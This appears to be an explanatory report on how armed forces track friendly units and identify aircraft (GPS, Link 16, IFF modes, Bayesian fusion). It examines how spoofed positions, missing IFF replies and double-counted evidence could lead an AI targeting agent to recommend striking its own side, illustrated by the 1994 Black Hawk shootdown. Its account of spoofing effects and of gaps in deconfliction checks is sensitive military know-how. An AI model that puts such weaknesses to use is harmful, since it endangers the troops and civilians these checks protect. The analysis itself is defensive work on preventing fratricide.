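# Spoofed friendly positions, failed identification and the risk that AI agents strike their own side

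## How armed forces keep track of their own side, and where AI agents come in

Fratricide, or friendly fire, occurs when a force attacks its own or allied people or equipment because it believes they are hostile or not there. Armed forces guard against it mainly by continuously tracking where their own units are and by asking unknown contacts to identify themselves. Both contribute to combat identification, the process of deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown.

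These methods rely on radio signals and data messages, any of which can be false, late or missing. Software already combines many of them before a person sees the result, and armed forces have begun to use AI for parts of that work. An AI agent goes further. It is a system built on an AI model that reads data, chooses its next steps and calls other programs, with or without a person approving each step. The question is whether one false friendly position, or one false or missing identification, could lead such an agent to recommend or carry out a strike on its own side. Nobody appears to have published a case of this happening after deliberate spoofing, meaning false signals or data that a receiver accepts as real, so the evidence is indirect and comes from theory, accident investigations, field records, laboratory experiments and reports on military AI.

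*Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress after the Gulf War, compares tracking friendly positions with identifying targets as ways to prevent friendly fire. Knowing where everyone is matters most for ground units still approaching the enemy, because it keeps them from straying into each other's path. In a close and confused fight, positions change faster than anyone can follow, so identifying individual targets becomes more important. Faulty navigation, poor communication, bad planning and occasional equipment failures together cause friendly fire at least as often as misidentification does.

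### From satellite signal to shared map

A modern position report usually starts with a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), of which the American GPS is the best known. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own location. The receiver compares the signal's arrival with its own clock and gets an apparent distance to that satellite. Leaving out small corrections, the relation for satellite *i* is

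ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where ρᵢ is the apparent distance, sᵢ the satellite's location, x the receiver's location, c the speed of light and b the error in the receiver's clock. The unknowns are three coordinates and the clock error, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Position and time come out of the same equations. A false signal can therefore shift either one, or both, and the clock turns out to matter for identification as well. Military GPS signals use encryption, which makes them much harder to forge than the open civilian ones.

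Next, the unit's radio puts the unit's position and identity into a message. On Link 16, the data network that many NATO aircraft, ships and air-defence units share, this message is called the PPLI (precise participant location and identification). Ground forces have their own versions, generally called blue force tracking because blue is the map colour for friendly units. *The Wrong Target* (Rasmussen, 2007), a staff-college thesis by a US Navy commander, described FBCB2, the most common American version at the time, as a set of rugged laptops connected by satellite links and ground stations into a kind of battlefield internet.

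In the last step, each new message moves a blue symbol on a shared map. The Link 16 terminals that Rasmussen describes automatically attach the friendly label once a unit has reported its position. A blue symbol therefore depends on two assumptions, that only friendly units can send messages on the network and that the sender's receiver has calculated the right position.

Even without enemy interference, the map lags behind the units' real positions. According to Rasmussen, both FBCB2 and the Link 16 terminals had problems with delay and accuracy in 2007. The equipment has since improved, but some delay is unavoidable. If a symbol is one minute old, a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour may be a kilometre from its marked position, and a jet at 900 kilometres an hour may be 15 kilometres away. The map also leaves out anyone who does not report, and only those who receive it can use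 it. When Rasmussen wrote, strike aircraft had no connection to FBCB2, so pilots did not have the ground commander's picture.

### Question and coded reply

The second method, IFF (identification friend or foe), grew out of a problem with early radar, which showed every aircraft as the same blip. In September 1939, British fighters shot down two friendly aircraft over eastern England after a false alarm. IFF is a radio system in which an interrogator sends a signal and a friendly transponder replies with a valid code.

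The exchange begins when a radar detects an object. The interrogator's antenna sits with the radar antenna and points the same way, so it can send a query along the radar beam. The aircraft's transponder checks that the query has a valid form and sends a reply in all directions. The interrogator matches the reply to the radar return by direction, and a friendly symbol appears beside that return on the operator's screen. In a networked system, the result also goes into the object's track, the running record of its position, motion and assigned identity, and from there to other displays.

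Matching replies to symbols is a weak point, because the reply comes from an aircraft while the symbol belongs to a track. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, operators of an airborne warning radar may watch an aircraft take off from an enemy airfield and reasonably label it hostile. If it passes close to a friendly aircraft or behind a mountain, the radar may lose it. When a distinct echo returns, the operators cannot tell which airfield that aircraft came from.

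The form of the question determines what kind of answer the transponder gives, and each kind is called a mode. Modes 1, 2 and 3 are not encrypted. RF Cafe, a reference site for radio engineers, describes Mode 1 as a cheap and non-secure way for ships to track aircraft and other ships. Mode 3 is the same as the civilian Mode A that airliners use, and its reply is one of 4,096 possible numbers. These modes help controllers sort traffic, but they are weak evidence of allegiance, since any transponder with the right number will give the right answer.

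Work on an encrypted mode began in 1954 and led to Mode 4. A Mode 4 question carries encrypted data, and a transponder that cannot validate the data stays silent. This protects friendly aircraft from an enemy who sends questions to make them reveal themselves. The reply also depends on secret keys, so an enemy cannot simply invent one. Encryption alone does not stop somebody from recording a genuine signal and sending it again, so the codes have to change often. They changed once a day under Mode 4 and change every few seconds under its successor, Mode 5 (Aviation Today, 2019). FlightGlobal also attributes the replacement to worries about Mode 4's range, its garbled replies and the security of its encryption algorithm.

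Mode 5 allows a final identification check before firing. According to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal-year 2014 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), a platform about to release a weapon can send a "lethal interrogation", and the target's Mode 5 transponder should reply even if its crew has left it in standby. Transponders also wait a random time before each reply, which keeps replies from aircraft flying close together from overlapping. The test office found that two of the main users, the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis warships, still needed to improve their use of the lethal interrogation.

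Mode 5 has a further level in which the transponder also sends the platform's satellite-derived position. The shared map and the IFF data can then rely on the same satellite fix. If that fix is wrong, the error may appear in both, so a match between them would not confirm the position.

NATO and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted Mode 5 to replace Mode 4 by 30 June 2020. But the NCI Agency, NATO's communications agency, only started a project to upgrade 16 Bulgarian air-defence radars, along with ships, helicopters and transport aircraft, in January of that year, according to its *Agency kicks off work on Bulgarian NATO Combat Identification System upgrades*. During such a transition, allies in the same airspace may not be able to answer each other's Mode 5 queries.

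### What a missing reply means

A valid encrypted IFF reply is positive evidence of a friend, but the Office of Technology Assessment points out that silence is not positive evidence of an enemy. Rasmussen likewise notes that a contact that does not answer may be a friendly unit with a broken set or a civilian without one. RF Cafe's page overstates what any IFF mode can do when it calls Mode 4 the only true method of determining friend or foe.

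A friend may also fail to reply for many other reasons. *Incorrect time or wrong key indicator*, by Saracino, Klappert and colleagues, describes a transponder that uses the time of day, a cryptographic key or both to decode the question and encode the reply. A friendly crew with yesterday's key or a clock that has drifted may therefore fail to answer a valid question. Bad satellite data can have the same effect if the clock takes its time from the satellite receiver. Mode 5 also works only along a line of sight, according to NAVAIR's *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone*, so a friend behind a ridge will not reply either. Sometimes the crew has switched the transponder off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they did so over Vietnam when entering enemy airspace, because they feared that a question from either side would make the transponder give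 them away.

How much a missing reply should count against an aircraft depends on who is likely to be in the air. Suppose there are 190 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy ones, and one friendly transponder in ten is not working. The interrogator would get no reply from 19 friends and 10 enemies, so about two out of three silent aircraft would be friendly. The Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion. When one side dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably a friend, and a missing reply will hardly justify firing.

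Yet forces do sometimes fire when they get no reply. A single aircraft that gets through to a carrier can do enormous harm, so in wartime the US Navy's rule at the time of the study was to presume an approaching aircraft hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least no threat. Fighters that defended a wide area with several layers of defence behind them used the opposite rule and held fire unless they had positive evidence of an enemy. Anyone who configures an AI agent to assign identities has to give it one of these defaults or something in between, and that choice affects how the agent treats a missing reply.

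Evidence that a contact is an enemy has to come from elsewhere, such as its radar emissions, how its engine alters a radar echo, where it took off and how it behaves. None of this is conclusive. In the Gulf War, the coalition's Syrian troops drove the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqis, and France and Iraq flew the same French aircraft.

### Spoofing, jamming, corrupted feeds and faults

Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver gets nothing usable, while spoofing supplies a usable but false signal. In a corrupted feed, the original signal was sound, but a software error or tampering inside the network later altered the data. Equipment can also develop faults. An operator may have trouble telling these problems apart.

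| Cause | What it can do to a position report | What it can do to an IFF result |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Friendly symbol appears in the wrong place and looks normal | Enemy aircraft gets a friendly symbol |
| Jamming | Reports stop, and the last known position may stay on the map | No reply, so the contact stays unknown |
| Corrupted feed | Position, time or identity changes on the way to the display | Friendly identity disappears or moves to another track |
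| Equipment fault | Reports stop, drift or repeat | No reply, or one that the interrogator cannot read |

A false IFF reply makes an enemy look like a friend, so it is the least direct cause of friendly fire. It endangers friendly forces later, if operators lose confidence in the system and stop relying on it. A lost reply or a displaced friendly symbol removes protection at once, and either can happen without enemy action. Congestion alone can cause a lost reply. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that in busy airspace hundreds of questions a second could saturate a transponder, which would then miss a critical one.

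Pentagon tests of Mode 5 provide two more examples. At a joint exercise off the US East Coast in 2013, an Aegis system could not come online at first because the published procedures for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. In the same exercise, some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identities directly over Link 16 because not every system had the latest version of the message standard. DOT&E reports that analysts had to reconstruct the data afterwards. An aircraft could therefore answer correctly and still lack a friendly label on another system's display. Because these problems were found in a test and the Navy corrected its manuals, they are better evidence of the kinds of fault to expect than of how common such faults are in current equipment.

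One way to detect a false position is to compare it with a measurement that does not depend on satellites. The patent text *GPS denial detection and reporting and mitigation* describes a system in which an aircraft sends its GPS position and a ground radar separately measures its position. A gap above a set threshold points to a problem with the GPS signal. This works only where a radar can detect the aircraft, and it does little for an infantry platoon in a town.

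### The agent's place in the targeting chain

The basic steps from detection to attack are the same whether people or machines carry them out. In Rasmussen's account, a sensor first picks up a target, and "either a human or automated process" then manages and fuses the information. Fusion means combining data from several sensors or reports into one estimate of where something is or what it is. A person or system must then declare the target hostile, friendly or unknown, apply the rules of engagement (the orders on when force is allowed) and decide whether to attack. The process can take anywhere from a few seconds to weeks.

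An AI agent could take over most of the middle of this chain. An agent supporting an artillery headquarters, for example, could collect the latest tracks, friendly position reports and identification results, and work out which of them describe the same object. It would then assign each object an identity and rank the hostile ones. Before proposing a strike, it would run a deconfliction check, which tests whether any known friendly position is too close to the target. Finally, it would pass a recommendation to a person or an order to a weapon. Because the check covers only known positions, it will find no conflict at a friendly unit's real location if the unit's symbol is missing or in the wrong place.

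Conventional software already performs several of these steps under fixed rules, whereas an AI agent chooses which steps to take. When two feeds disagree, it might query another sensor, which would be an improvement on many fixed systems, or it might proceed on the basis of one feed. It also summarizes the data for the next user, and the summary can omit important distinctions. "No IFF reply" may mean that the aircraft did not respond, that nobody interrogated it, or that the interrogator was off. If the feed records all three as the same blank, neither the agent nor the officer who reads its summary can tell them apart.

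Armies have long faced a version of this problem. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that an artillery battery that cannot see its target assumes the forward observer's identification is accurate and cannot confirm it. A commander who gets targets from an AI agent is in the same position unless another source is available.

It therefore matters a great deal whether the agent adds a check or replaces one. According to the same study, 90 per cent reliability would be adequate in a system used as a final check on top of current procedures, but disastrous in one that replaced them. For example, if existing procedures hypothetically passed 10 of every 1,000 friendly contacts as targets, adding a check that caught 90 per cent of errors would reduce that to 1, whereas using the check alone would pass 100. The lower figure holds only if the check's errors are independent of earlier ones,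 and they are not when a deconfliction check uses the same friendly map as the rest of the chain.

AI agents also differ in how much they may do without a person. Some only sort information while people choose the targets. Others name a target and wait for approval. Agents with more autonomy act unless a supervisor intervenes in time, so they go ahead if the supervisor is distracted, just as they would if the supervisor consented. The most autonomous are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no further human decision once somebody has activated them.

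A person's approval is only as useful as their means of checking. An officer with ten minutes and a radio can call the unit that should be near the target, but if the same officer has ten seconds and only the agent's map, a false position will get through almost as easily as it would in an autonomous weapon. Even an officer with enough time may not check, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without comparing it with other information.

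## Theory: how one wrong input can turn a friend into a target

A wrong input puts a friend in danger when it changes the identity assigned to a contact, the coordinates of a strike or the result of a safety check. This can happen in four main ways, and each is possible even when the AI agent's software works as designed.

### Four paths to a friendly target

A friendly unit may drop off the list of known friends because its radio, transponder or satellite receiver has stopped working. A radar or camera still detects the vehicle, and an agent may judge it hostile because it matches no known friend. This reasoning is sound only if the list is complete. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that knowing where every nearby friend is would amount to perfect identification, because everything else would be the enemy. It cites a computer simulation of land combat in which friendly fire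 disappeared once forces had such knowledge. But if 20 friendly vehicles are in an area and only 19 report, a rule that treats everything else as hostile will always be wrong about the twentieth, however good the radar is.

A friend may instead appear on the map in the wrong place. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, a 2018 conference paper by Bodenmüller of Airbus, describes how command systems handle a new report under NATO's standard identification process. The software looks for an existing track that fits the report and, if it finds none, opens a new track at the reported position. A displaced friendly report can therefore split one vehicle into two objects, a friendly symbol where there is no vehicle and a radar detection with no friendly report attached. This is harder to notice than a missing unit because the number of friendly symbols is still correct.

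Tracking software can also swap the identities of a friendly and an enemy aircraft when they pass too close together for the radar to separate them. The friend then gets the hostile label and all the evidence behind it. Farrell (2022) argues in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* that software should attach the mixed identity to both tracks until new evidence separates them. Evidence that identifies one aircraft then identifies the other too. If one turns out to be a civilian, the software automatically concludes that the other is the adversary, which Farrell presents as a way to shorten targeting decisions.

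Suppose that exactly one of two separated aircraft is friendly and that enemies almost never give a valid IFF reply. A reply beside one track then implies with near certainty that the other aircraft is hostile, even though no sensor has collected new data on it. This deduction is valid, but it passes errors from one track to the other. If one reply in ten appears beside the wrong track, the probability that the other aircraft is hostile is only about 90 per cent.

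Finally, friendly coordinates can end up in the target field of a strike request even when everyone has identified the enemy correctly. A forward observer's report usually involves two positions, the observer's own and the target's, and the second often depends on the first:

target position = observer's position + distance and direction to the target

The Office of Technology Assessment found that misplaced artillery fire in the Second World War often came from observers who located the target correctly relative to themselves but reported their own position wrongly. The whole error passes into the target coordinates. An AI agent that extracts coordinates from a radio transcript could make a cruder version of this mistake by copying the observer's position into the target field.

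### What silence is worth

Whether a missing IFF reply should change an aircraft's identity depends on how often friends and enemies fail to reply. Bayes' rule states the relation, and it is easiest to use in the form of odds:

P(hostile | evidence) / P(friend | evidence) = [P(hostile) / P(friend)] × [P(evidence | hostile) / P(evidence | friend)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, or how common enemies are among contacts before anyone looks at the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the evidence turns up with an enemy than with a friend.

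In an invented case with no neutral aircraft, 10 per cent of contacts are hostile. When interrogated, 2 per cent of friends and 99 per cent of enemies give no valid reply, so silence is 49.5 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. Among 1,000 contacts, 18 of the 900 friends and 99 of the 100 enemies are silent. A silent aircraft is therefore hostile with a probability of 99/117, or about 85 per cent.

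If the interrogator has a fault and misses half of all friends, there are 450 silent friends instead of 18, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.98, and the probability that a silent aircraft is hostile is only 18 per cent. An agent that does not know about the fault will still calculate 85 per cent, which would be correct if the interrogator were working properly.

Even a suspected fault in the interrogator should greatly reduce confidence that a silent contact is hostile. If there is one chance in ten that the interrogator is missing half of all friends, the share of friends who appear silent is 0.9 × 2 per cent + 0.1 × 50 per cent, or 6.8 per cent. The probability that a silent contact is hostile is then about 62 per cent.

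A probability does not settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a study for the Pentagon's air-defence planners, combined the two. He used five labels, from "hostile" through three kinds of unknown to "friend", and assumed that in general only "hostile" leads directly to an attack. An aircraft should get that label when the likelihood ratio of all the evidence exceeds

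T = [P(friend) / P(hostile)] × (C₁ / C₂)

where C₁ is the extra cost of calling a friend "hostile" instead of "unknown, assume enemy", and C₂ is the cost avoided by calling an enemy "hostile" instead of "unknown, assume enemy". In his example 90 per cent of contacts are friends, which gives prior odds of 9, and his invented costs supply another factor of 9. The threshold is therefore 81. Contacts with a ratio between 6.3 and 81 become "unknown, assume enemy", and those between 1.8 and 6.3 become "unknown, evaluated".

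The invented silences fall on different sides of these thresholds:

| How the agent treats the silence | Likelihood ratio | Probability hostile | Label under Ralston's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report from a working interrogator | 49.5 | 85% | Unknown, assume enemy |
| One report from an interrogator that misses half of all friends | 1.98 | 18% | Unknown, evaluated |
| Two displays of one interrogator, counted as independent | 2,450 | 99.6% | Hostile |

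So under these costs a single silence is not enough for an attack, even with a working interrogator. Counting it twice is.

### Counting one fault twice

In the last row of the table, two displays in different rooms both show no reply, and the agent wrongly multiplies 49.5 by 49.5. One interrogator feeds both displays, so once the first shows no reply, the second will too, whether the aircraft is a friend or an enemy. The second display's true likelihood ratio is therefore 1. Multiplying would be right if the displays had separate interrogators that failed independently. If the interrogator is also the faulty one from the example above, the correct probability that the aircraft is an enemy is 18 per cent, but the agent's figure is 99.6 per cent.

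Double counting is harder to spot when the sources look different than when the displays are identical. Suppose a friendly aircraft does not answer IFF and is also missing from the shared map. Suppose too, again with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of friends are missing from the map and that no enemy ever appears on it as a friend. The missing symbol then has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 85 per cent to about 99 per cent. But a failed satellite receiver can both remove the position report and disrupt the clock that the transponder needs. If every aircraft with a silent transponder is missing from the map for that reason, the map adds no information and the probability goes back to 85 per cent.

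Ralston noted that the identification data on a command network may reflect earlier observations with a similar sensor, so the network and a local sensor can share errors. To keep the example simple, he assumed that this correlation was negligible, and he listed partial correlation as a topic for further research. The assumption can change the result in his own invented tables, where the likelihood ratios against an aircraft are 2.25 for no IFF reply, 5 for a visual sighting that indicates an enemy, 6 for a hostile radar signature and 4 for a hostile label on the network. Their product is 270, above the threshold of 81. If the network label only repeats the visual sighting, it adds no evidence, so the product is 67.5 and the aircraft no longer counts as hostile.

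Real sources often lie somewhere between copies and independent witnesses. For measurements with normally distributed errors, equal variance and a correlation of ρ between any two, *k* sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones, a result that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take from earlier work on combining forecasts and measurements. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of further sources can bring the total above two. With a correlation of 1, a thousand sources are worth one.

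More sensors help when their errors are independent. Ralston added three mediocre sources (compliance with airspace rules, point of origin and observed hostile action) to his original four. With the system set to recognise half of all enemies, the share of friends it declared hostile fell from about 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. He said the improvement would hold only if the new sensors were not correlated with the old ones. The neighbouring air-defence batteries that confirmed one another's error in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 did not meet that condition.

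### A safety check that passes

A deconfliction check should stop some of these errors before a strike. It measures the distance from the target to each known friendly position and blocks the strike if any is closer than a set limit. Suppose the limit is 500 metres and a friendly vehicle's symbol is 800 metres from its true position. A camera detects the vehicle, the agent finds no friendly symbol there, and it proposes a strike. The check measures 800 metres to the nearest friendly symbol and allows the strike, even though the target is the friendly vehicle itself.

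The direction of the error does not matter here. An 800-metre displacement puts the symbol more than 500 metres from every point within 300 metres of the vehicle, so the check will pass a strike on any of those points. It will also block strikes around the false symbol, where there is no friend to protect.

A bigger limit helps only if the position error can be bounded. To keep every strike at least *r* metres from a friend whose reported position may be off by up to *e* metres, the limit has to be *r* + *e*. Protecting friends out to 500 metres with an 800-metre error would need a limit of 1,300 metres, which closes off nearly seven times as much ground and may make the check useless in a close fight. When the error comes from an ordinary delay, the agent can work out the bound from the age of the report and the vehicle's likely speed. With spoofing, the error can be large even when the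 report is fresh and its stated accuracy is good.

One false position can also both create the bad target and defeat the check. Suppose an observer reports an enemy 800 metres to the north, but the observer's receiver gives a position 800 metres south of the true one. Adding 800 metres north to the false position makes the observer's actual location the target. If the same receiver feeds the shared map, the observer's symbol is 800 metres south of the target, so the strike passes the 500-metre check even though the agent has followed the correct procedure at every step. The strike would also pass a second check against another copy of the same map, but a radio call asking the observer to describe the surroundings might reveal the error.

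### Published ways to combine identity evidence

Military engineers have worked on these problems for decades, and some of their methods handle them better than simple multiplication does. NATO's standard, STANAG 4162, uses Bayes' rule. In Bodenmüller's account, the software first attaches each report to a track, then looks it up in a table for that type of source, which lists how probable the report would be for each kind of object. Another table converts this into allegiance, such as own forces, enemy forces or non-aligned. The software multiplies the results from all the sources, applies a "force mix ratio" (the prior share of each allegiance in the area) and weighs the outcome by a table of losses for wrong decisions. It then recommends the identity with the lowest expected loss.

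The tables can reflect conditions. Bodenmüller gives the example of a separate table for a jammed radar, which lowered 85 per cent to 18 in the IFF example. But a person or a system has to notice the jamming and select that table.

Stroscher and Schneider, two engineers who supported the drafting of the standard, write in their 2000 paper *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* that the multiplication assumes conditional independence. For an aircraft of a given true identity, an error in one source must not make an error in another more likely. Sources that share an interrogator violate this condition. Stroscher and Schneider's feasibility study found that imprecise prior data caused no problem as long as the sensors were known and contributed something to identification. This suggests that small errors in the tables may do little harm, but the tables don't accurately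 describe a sensor with an undetected fault.

The standard process also alerts the operator to conflicts, such as when one source makes an identity very likely and another makes it very unlikely, or when the combined evidence clashes with the expected mix of forces. These alerts are useful against a single false input when a sound source contradicts it. They are much weaker against correlated errors, because sources with the same error agree with each other. The published contents list of *STANAG 4162* (2009), an edition since superseded, includes a chapter called "Fusion options regarding dependencies", so the standard did not ignore the issue.

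The form in which systems exchange data affects whether anyone can find the duplicates. Bodenmüller criticises the exchange of finished identities over networks such as Link 16, because the receiver cannot assess the evidence behind them. He prefers to send the evidence from each source. The agent in the earlier example would then receive "no reply, interrogator 3" twice instead of "hostile" from two systems.

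Other methods can represent ignorance directly, whereas Bayes' rule has to express it as a probability. In Dempster–Shafer theory, a source can assign part of its belief to a set such as "friend or neutral" without dividing it between them. Each identity then has a range. The lower end is the belief that definitely supports it, and the upper end, called its plausibility, is all the belief that does not contradict it. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) gives an invented combat example in which the belief that an aircraft is friendly is 0.16 and the plausibility is 0.73. Showing an officer both numbers instead of a single label would warn them that the evidence was thin.

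The usual Dempster–Shafer rule for combining sources can still give strange results. Farrell retells an example from Zadeh in which one doctor gives a 99 per cent chance of migraine and 1 per cent of stroke, while another gives 99 per cent for allergies and 1 per cent for stroke. The rule discards everything on which they disagree and concludes that the patient has certainly had a stroke. Farrell prefers the transferable belief model, which keeps the disagreement and gives 99.99 per cent to "something else". Much of the paradox arises because each doctor gives the other's main diagnosis zero chance. If each gave it 0.1 per cent, the ordinary calculation would make stroke about 5 per cent likely. Identification by exclusion also assigns a zero, because it treats a friend missing from the friendly list as impossible.

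Farrell's model has two rules for combining evidence. The AND rule assumes that every source is reliable. The OR rule assumes only that at least one of them is, without specifying which, and Farrell uses it when evidence may belong to either of two tracks. The OR rule gives vaguer answers, but it does not turn a doubtful match into a firm identity. Neither rule removes duplicate reports by itself. If a report assigns 0.8 of its belief to "hostile" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, combining it with a copy of itself under the AND rule raises "hostile" to 0.96. Shao and colleagues point to the cautious rule as an alternative for evidence that may overlap. This rule is idempotent, meaning that combining a report with itself leaves it unchanged.

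There is an equivalent for estimates of position. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) starts from two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Combining them as independent measurements gives a variance of 0.5, but if they are copies, the extra precision does not exist. Covariance intersection avoids the mistake by combining the two variances with weights that add up to one:

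1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

With both variances equal to 1, the combined variance is 1 whatever the weight. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the result stays consistent when the correlation is unknown, meaning that it does not overstate its precision. The method is pessimistic because it treats the data as fully correlated, so it cannot benefit from sources that really are independent.

This guarantee depends on each estimate having a correct error margin. If two copies of a spoofed position are both 800 metres wrong, each with a stated accuracy of 10 metres, covariance intersection will return the same wrong position with the same stated accuracy. The method protects against double counting but not against deception. Filters that reject satellite positions when they conflict with motion sensor data address the deception directly, though they have their own limits.

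Another approach is to screen out suspect sources. *Credible fusion of evidence in distributed system subject to cyberattacks* (2024) simulated a reconnaissance network that sorted targets into drones, land combat vehicles and personnel. Only four of the 20 nodes supplied abnormal evidence, and the 16 normal nodes still reached the same result as the reference calculation. But if a false friendly position reaches an agent through several systems, the false reports may be the majority, and a method that screens out outliers could then discard the one correct radar reading.

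The most direct remedy is to record where information came from. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists common causes of hidden correlation, including a shared map, a shared prior assumption and a data stream that already contains another stream's measurements. It recommends that systems exchange only what is new in each measurement where possible, and that they keep comparing actual errors with predicted ones, since a persistent gap suggests an overlooked correlation or timing fault. An air-defence unit can make this comparison with friendly aircraft on exercises, but in war it has far fewer chances to learn the true identity of silent contacts.

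### Fixed rules and a language model

The older alternative to this mathematics is a rule in words. In Ralston's example, a unit may engage if a visual sighting or the radar signature indicates an enemy, and if neither IFF nor the command network indicates a friend. An interrogator that has stopped working always satisfies the IFF half of the second condition, because it never indicates a friend. But the rule behaves the same way each time, so testers can find the gap, and engineers can close it by adding "and the interrogator is working".

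*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) contrasts conventional software with agents built on large language models. It argues that conventional systems need standard coordinates and consistent labels, and that a simple one would probably display the most confident sensor's result with a count of how many others agreed. Duplicate reports would inflate that count. Unlike a rule or a table, a language-model agent can interpret untidy information and take the initiative to look for more. It could read a maintenance message saying that an interrogator has been unreliable since morning, connect this with a silent aircraft and ask for another check, even though no programmer had foreseen the situation. The comparison is conceptual and includes no measurements of how well such agents identify targets.

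The agent usually doesn't state probabilities. It might write that "IFF and the network both indicate a hostile aircraft" without assigning a number to silence or to the dependence between the two. Nobody can then check its arithmetic, and a small change in wording could affect its conclusion.

Shao and colleagues designed experiments to separate errors in arithmetic from errors caused by missing information. They gave four language models invented cases with two sources and three reports from each source. Each report had a 65 per cent chance of being right, and the dependence between reports from the same source ranged from none to complete. The prompts stated all of this, so each case had an exact answer. Some prompts also told the model to count each source only once.

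When the reports were independent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to ignore repeated sources in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the exact one because they discarded real evidence. The added error almost equalled the error built into the rule, which means that their answers without the instruction had been nearly perfect. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction hurt accuracy when the reports were independent and improved it when they were copies. A general order to ignore repeated sources cannot replace knowing how the sources depend on each other. The strong models did well when the prompt stated how reliable the sources were and how they depended on each other, but a combat agent may have neither piece of information.

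Language models also have trouble weighing outside evidence against their own prior views. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models. On arithmetic problems, the models gave their prior view between 0.20 and 0.65 of the weight that Bayes' rule requires, and less when the outside answer came from a tool than when it came from a user. An IFF result would normally reach an agent as a tool's output. If an agent gave the 1-to-9 prior odds in the IFF example a weight of 0.4, it would put the probability that the aircraft is hostile at 95 per cent instead of 85 after a working interrogator received no reply. This is only an illustration, since nobody measured these weights on aircraft identification.

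Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge a proposed answer and, separately, to solve the problem with that answer in view. In a set of logic problems, models went on to use answers that they had correctly rejected as invalid in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. An agent might likewise recognise, when asked, that a friendly position is too old to trust, and still rely on it for a recommendation. Tests would have to cover how the agent later uses the data as well as whether it can spot the problem.

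Asking the model directly for the missing likelihood ratio is unreliable. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that doing so in a forecasting system produced inflated weights that often pointed in the wrong direction. Asking how typical the observation would be under each hypothesis, then calculating the ratio from the two scores, worked better. For IFF, this method would require the agent to consider how often friends are silent as well as how often enemies are. Its scores would still be guesses unless they came from tests of the actual interrogator.

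A second language model is not an independent reviewer either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Even two models with entirely different weaknesses would reach the same wrong conclusion if both read a friendly position that was 800 metres off and had nothing to check it against.

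## Accident investigations: aircraft shot down by their own side in 1994, 2024 and 2026

Human crews fired on their own side over northern Iraq in 1994, over the Red Sea in 2024 and, according to press reports, over Kuwait in 2026. No published finding in these cases involves an AI agent. The cases are relevant because the crews had to interpret the kind of inputs an agent would receive, including missing IFF replies and incomplete lists of friendly aircraft. In the first two cases, investigators could later compare what the crews believed with what other people and systems nearby had recorded.

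### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

In 1991 a US-led coalition set up a no-fly zone for Iraqi aircraft over northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in this zone, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and a US political adviser.

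An Air Force accident board investigated for 42 days. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which carries out inquiries for Congress, later reviewed the board's work and interviewed more than 160 people. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) gives a sequence of events and corrects the board's explanation of the missing IFF replies.

The F-15s were supposed to search the zone with radar that morning before any other aircraft entered, but two helicopters were already there. The daily flight schedule gave no times for the helicopters, only the note "as required", because their flights were hard to plan. The F-15 pilots did not know about them, so any aircraft they found in the zone would look as if it did not belong.

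A US AWACS aircraft, a large jet with a long-range radar and a team of controllers, was flying over Turkey to watch the zone and identify unknown aircraft. Its crew knew that the Black Hawks had left the town of Zakhu and were flying east into the zone. The fighter pilots twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS crew, but nobody on board told them about the helicopters. The Black Hawk crews could not hear the exchange because they were on a different radio frequency.

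### The wrong code and the missing replies

The F-15 pilots interrogated the contacts several times. The helicopters' transponders could answer in three modes.

| Mode | What the helicopters sent | How the fighters used it | What the fighter pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a general code | The code for outside the zone | Looked for the code for inside the zone | No reply |
| 2, a code for the individual aircraft | The correct code for that day | Not in the lead pilot's briefing, although standing orders made it a primary check | No reply |
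| 4, encrypted | Unknown | Interrogated | No reply, except perhaps briefly on the first attempt |

The president of the accident board concluded that the wrong Mode 1 code had prevented a Mode 1 reply, but GAO found that he was mistaken. An Air Force task force had compared the settings that the lead pilot described with the way the equipment worked. On two of the four attempts to get a reply that the pilot described in testimony, the fighter should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. The board's report left out one of these two, the fourth attempt, which he made when he was closer to the helicopters and AWACS was picking up their replies increasingly often.

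The helicopters did have the wrong code, but that does not explain the blank screen, and the Air Force analysis could not establish what does. According to GAO's account, one US aircraft can receive a friendly aircraft's replies while another doesn't, for reasons that nobody has found. A designer who accepted the board president's explanation might overlook this, program an agent to check that friendly crews had set the right code, and consider the problem solved.

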